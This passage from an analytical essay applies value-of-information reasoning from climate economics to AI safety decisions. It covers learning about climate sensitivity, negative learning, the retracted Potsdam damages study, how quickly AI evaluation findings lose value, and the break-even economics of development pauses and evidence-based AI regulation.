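Climate change is like the second row, because one more year of emissions adds only a little to the harm that nobody can prevent. A dangerous AI system that spreads within months is like the last row. If the information arrives at once, it is worth most to the reckless decision-maker, but if it arrives after five years, it is worth more to the careful one unless k is low.

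Hedging reduces the loss from waiting here too. Under the limited release described in the section on evaluations, perfect information is worth 0.775. If k is 1, the loss from a year's delay is about 0.21, less than a quarter of the loss after a full release.

### Assumed dates and the record

An economist who models learning has to choose when the uncertainty will be resolved. In *Sequential Climate Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Valverde, Jacoby and Kaufman divided the future into two periods, 2000–2010 and 2010–2050. They assumed that policymakers would know the climate's sensitivity, the rate at which the oceans take up heat and the size of the damages before choosing a policy for the second period. In Manne and Richels' model, as Valverde and colleagues describe it, the world learns in 2020 which of three levels of damage it faces. It then leaves emissions unlimited if damages are low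 and cuts them to half their 1990 level if damages are high. Yohe also chose 2020. The modelers assumed these dates to make the calculation possible and did not intend them as forecasts, but the estimated value of information depends on them.

*Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2025) lists the official ranges for climate sensitivity. The IPCC now gives each of these "likely" ranges at least a 66% chance of containing the true value.

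| Year | Source | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | US National Academy of Sciences | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 1990, 1995 and 2001 | IPCC | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2 to 4.5°C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5 to 4°C |

The 2010 date was too early, since the IPCC widened its range in 2013. By 2021 the range was half as wide as in 1979, which is real progress, although Gasser and colleagues describe the narrowing over the six reports as small. Even after those 42 years, the estimate was still well short of the perfect knowledge that the models with a 2020 date assumed.

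Knowledge of damages, which Yohe and Nordhaus and Popp found especially valuable, has advanced less. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, from 147 studies published over 20 years. After adjusting the estimates to the model structures and discount rates that experts consider best, they obtained an average of $283 and a 90% range of $32 to $874. The top of that range is 27 times the bottom, partly because of disagreement about discount rates.

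### Which part of the answer comes first

It takes a long time to learn climate sensitivity fully because random variation in the weather hides the warming signal. *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) reviews earlier models in which a planner updates her beliefs from each year's temperature. Kelly and Kolstad (1999) found that a planner would need about 90 years to learn how much heat the oceans can absorb. Later work on climate sensitivity also found very slow learning, and in some models learning takes thousands of years if a second parameter in the temperature equation is also unknown.

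Kelly and Tan confirmed that it takes 50 to 100 years to estimate climate sensitivity precisely, meaning to rule out values more than 5% from the truth with 95% confidence. But they argued that policy depends mainly on whether sensitivity is very high, which a planner can learn far sooner. Their prior had a mean of 2.76°C, and they counted anything at least 1.5°C above the mean as the dangerous tail. If the true value is moderate, each year's observation near the middle is evidence against that tail. The planner would need about 17 years, on average, to reduce the tail's probability to 0.1%.

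In the model, emissions after about 16 years are close to the level the policymaker would choose with perfect information. Even if the true climate sensitivity is 5°C, they are within 1% of that level after 14 years. Decades of further learning would improve the science but hardly change the optimal policy.

The IPCC's ranges allow a rough test of this claim. Freeman and colleagues fitted a probability curve to the range in each of the last two reports. On those curves, the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C fell from 8.4% in 2013 to about 0.4% in 2021. The chance of a value above 4.26°C, where Kelly and Tan's tail begins, fell only from about 22% to 12%. The most extreme values became implausible fairly fast, but eight years after the paper, scientists were still far from ruling out the whole tail. Kelly and Tan's planner knows the equation that governs temperature and lacks only one number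 in it, whereas scientists must also work out how much aerosols have cooled the planet.

Models also differ on how the prospect of learning should change policy today. In Kelly and Tan's model, uncertainty without learning adds $22.94 to the best carbon tax, while uncertainty with learning adds only $8.84, because the planner can wait to see whether she needs the stricter policy. In Lemoine and Rudik's *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* (2017), learning raises the tax instead. In their version of DICE, the best tax in 2005 was $7.80 a tonne of carbon dioxide with no uncertainty, $7.87 with uncertainty but no learning, and $8.52 with both. Their policymaker expects to revise her estimate but does not know in which direction, and she can cope better with bad news if the planet is cooler.

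Lemoine and Rudik also considered whether a policymaker should allow more emissions, since a stronger signal would reveal the climate's sensitivity sooner. That benefit alone favours a lower tax. But faster learning also makes her future beliefs more volatile, which is a disadvantage when high sensitivity does disproportionate harm, and this effect was larger. They could not identify why their results differ from those of other models. Assuming that answers will come soon is therefore not enough to justify a weaker policy now.

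### The same news for different policymakers

Even timely news may not move policy in the direction its advocates expect. Freeman and colleagues measure a policymaker's willingness to pay to avoid climate damage by the average of the square of climate sensitivity. This equals the square of her best estimate plus the variance, so a higher estimate and greater uncertainty both justify more action.

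They compared a policymaker who simply adopts the IPCC's range with a sceptic whose best estimate is 2°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C, and who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Working out the averages from their curves gives:

| Policymaker | Before reading | After the 2013 report alone | After the 2021 report alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the IPCC's range | – | 14.2 | 11.5 |
| Sceptic who updates | 8.0 | 7.6 | 10.1 |

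The 2021 report is good news for the first policymaker, because its narrower range removes much of the risk of extreme warming, but bad news for the sceptic, because it raises her best estimate to 3.09°C. The 2013 report also raised her estimate, to 2.46°C, but it reduced her uncertainty enough to make her slightly less willing to act. People who accept climate science but don't support stronger policy may therefore be reasoning consistently, though Freeman and colleagues do not claim this is the only explanation.

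The date of arrival matters for Peck and Teisberg's largest values, which require information early enough to end a bad policy. The 2013 report would not have persuaded this sceptic even if she had believed every word of it.

### When learning leads away from the truth

A resolution date also implies that the answer will be right when it arrives. In April 2024, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* projecting that climate change would reduce world output by 19%, or $38 trillion a year, by mid-century. According to the institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), faulty economic data for Uzbekistan in 1995–1999 disproportionately influenced the results, and critics argued that the study had understated its statistical uncertainty by ignoring correlations between regions. A revised analysis gave 17%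 and $32 trillion, but it had not yet been peer-reviewed. The researchers retracted the paper in December 2025, nearly 20 months after publication.

How much harm such an error does depends on the decision. The original study put damages at six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, and the revision put them at five times. A government deciding whether to adopt that limit would make the same choice with either figure. A government that set a carbon tax in proportion to the original damage estimate would have set it about a fifth too high. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research maintained in August 2025 that the core findings held.

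The timing of a correction matters too. Suppose a mistaken study leads a developer to deploy an unsafe system, and the correction comes 20 months later. By then, only about 3% of the harm has become unavoidable if k is 0.02, but about 80% has if k is 1. Waiting two years for another team to confirm a result would lose little of its value in the first case and most of it in the second.

Sometimes a whole field moves away from the truth for years, which climate researchers call *negative learning*. In the early 1980s, estimates of how much ozone industrial chemicals would destroy were falling. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. More data does not prevent negative learning if the right explanation is missing from the model. A Bayesian who gives the truth zero probability will become steadily more confident in something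 else. For example, Hammitt and Shlyakhter's Bayesian combination of expert opinion left only climate sensitivities of 1°C or less.

Negative learning can be hard to recognise even afterwards. When the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range from 2 to 1.5°C in 2013, it seemed to be correcting an overconfident 2007 report. But in 2021 it raised the bottom to 2.5°C, and if that range is right, the 2013 change was a step in the wrong direction.

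### Why answers about AI lose value faster

AI capabilities change much faster than the climate. METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, though not robust, is about four times its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released seven months earlier. Peck and Teisberg thought it acceptable for climate research to take 20 years to produce an answer, but an AI research programme that took that long would report on systems that nobody had used for many years.

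Some releases are also permanent. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, so later information can still prevent some of the harm. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy. Evidence that the model is unsafe is then worth up to 1.5 the day before publication and almost nothing to the developer the day after, though it may still help others prepare defences.

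Climate sensitivity stays roughly the same while scientists study it, so a good measurement made today will still be useful in 2050. A score from an AI evaluation describes one model, so it can lose value when the developer replaces that model. Suppose this happens every three months, and a finding keeps 90% of its value each time. A finding that arrives a year late still has about two-thirds of its value. If it keeps only half each time, about 6% is left.

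This favours quick research over thorough research. Suppose a three-month study would be worth 40% as much as a one-year study if both delivered their results immediately. The short study is worth more than three times as much as the long one if half the value carries over to each new model, but the long study is worth nearly twice as much if 90% carries over.

Capability scores for one model probably apply poorly to later models, but methods can stay useful for longer. OpenAI, for example, used the same honeypot test on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A method can still stop working if newer models learn to recognise it. Researchers can make their findings last longer by studying what successive models have in common, though they cannot be sure in advance which findings will transfer.

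### Pauses as purchases of time

A pause in AI development delays a system's benefits, and the value of the time gained depends on what people learn or build in it. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being unsafe, with the usual payoffs. A careful developer would release it now, for an expected payoff of 0.69. Perfect information would add 0.3, and the 80% test from the section on evaluations would add 0.14. The table shows how likely the research must be to succeed for the pause to break even, assuming that the pause only delays the benefit and the discount rate is 5%.

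| Length of pause | Chance needed of a perfect test | Chance needed of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Six weeks | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| One year | 12% | 25% |
| Two years | 24% | 50% |

The first two lengths match OpenAI's halt in September 2026 and Anthropic's delay in training its next model. On these assumptions, such short pauses need little justification, but 11 days is probably too short to invent a much better test. In a few days or weeks, a company can mostly do engineering work, such as tightening containment or building a faster way to shut a model down, which makes later tests less dangerous.

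Amodei has called for "an extra year or two". If researchers had a 10% chance of producing a perfect test in each year, a one-year pause would fall just short of the 12% chance needed to justify it, and a two-year pause would give a 19% chance, short of the 24% needed. These requirements depend heavily on the risk. If the system has a 2% chance of being unsafe, releasing it is worth less and information about it is worth more, so the chance needed for a one-year pause drops from 12% to about 3%. Above a risk of 3.2%, a careful developer would not release the system anyway, so she loses nothing by pausing.

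Under Amodei's 2025 forecasts, a two-year pause would move his earliest date for very powerful AI only to 2028 or 2029, still before he expected interpretability to provide a reliable scan for dangerous models. So the pause would also have to speed up the research, for example by moving engineers from building models to testing them, or researchers would have to use the extra time for more modest tests that they could finish sooner.

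A pause with a fixed length can end before anyone has learned anything, or continue after the question has been answered. Anthropic attributed its pause on general releases to classifiers that were not good enough, which gives that pause a condition for ending. Its length can then depend on the result, but only if someone checks honestly whether the classifiers have improved. The estimates in the table also hold only if the benefit is still available after the wait. A company that pauses alone may lose it to a competitor, and society may then face a similar risk from the competitor's system without having gained any time.

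### Whether to wait for evidence

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

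*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help to produce it. One reason to wait for evidence is that a premature rule may measure the wrong thing. A law based on time horizons, for example, would have given no clear result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rules are often hard to repeal, so a bad one can do harm for years. It can also erode the public trust that governments will need if the danger proves real.

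In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. They want governments to first adopt rules that help people find and study the risks of AI.

The illustrative example supports the concern about high standards of proof. In the example, society should stop a release once the risk of harm exceeds 3.2%, but a regulator who waited until harm was more likely than not would allow releases with risks of up to 50%. Demanding that much proof is reasonable only if wrongly stopping a system does about as much harm as wrongly releasing one. That may be true of many ordinary products, and people who think AI is one of them will set the standard higher.

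Waiting cost little in Peck and Teisberg's first study only because governments hedged and the research went ahead. A decision to wait for evidence on AI doesn't guarantee hedging or research, since developers hold much of that evidence and can restrict what outside evaluators publish.

Both sides of the dispute favour rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents or give outside researchers access to models. These rules cost much less than a ban and are easier to reverse. Their main effect is that people learn the answer sooner.
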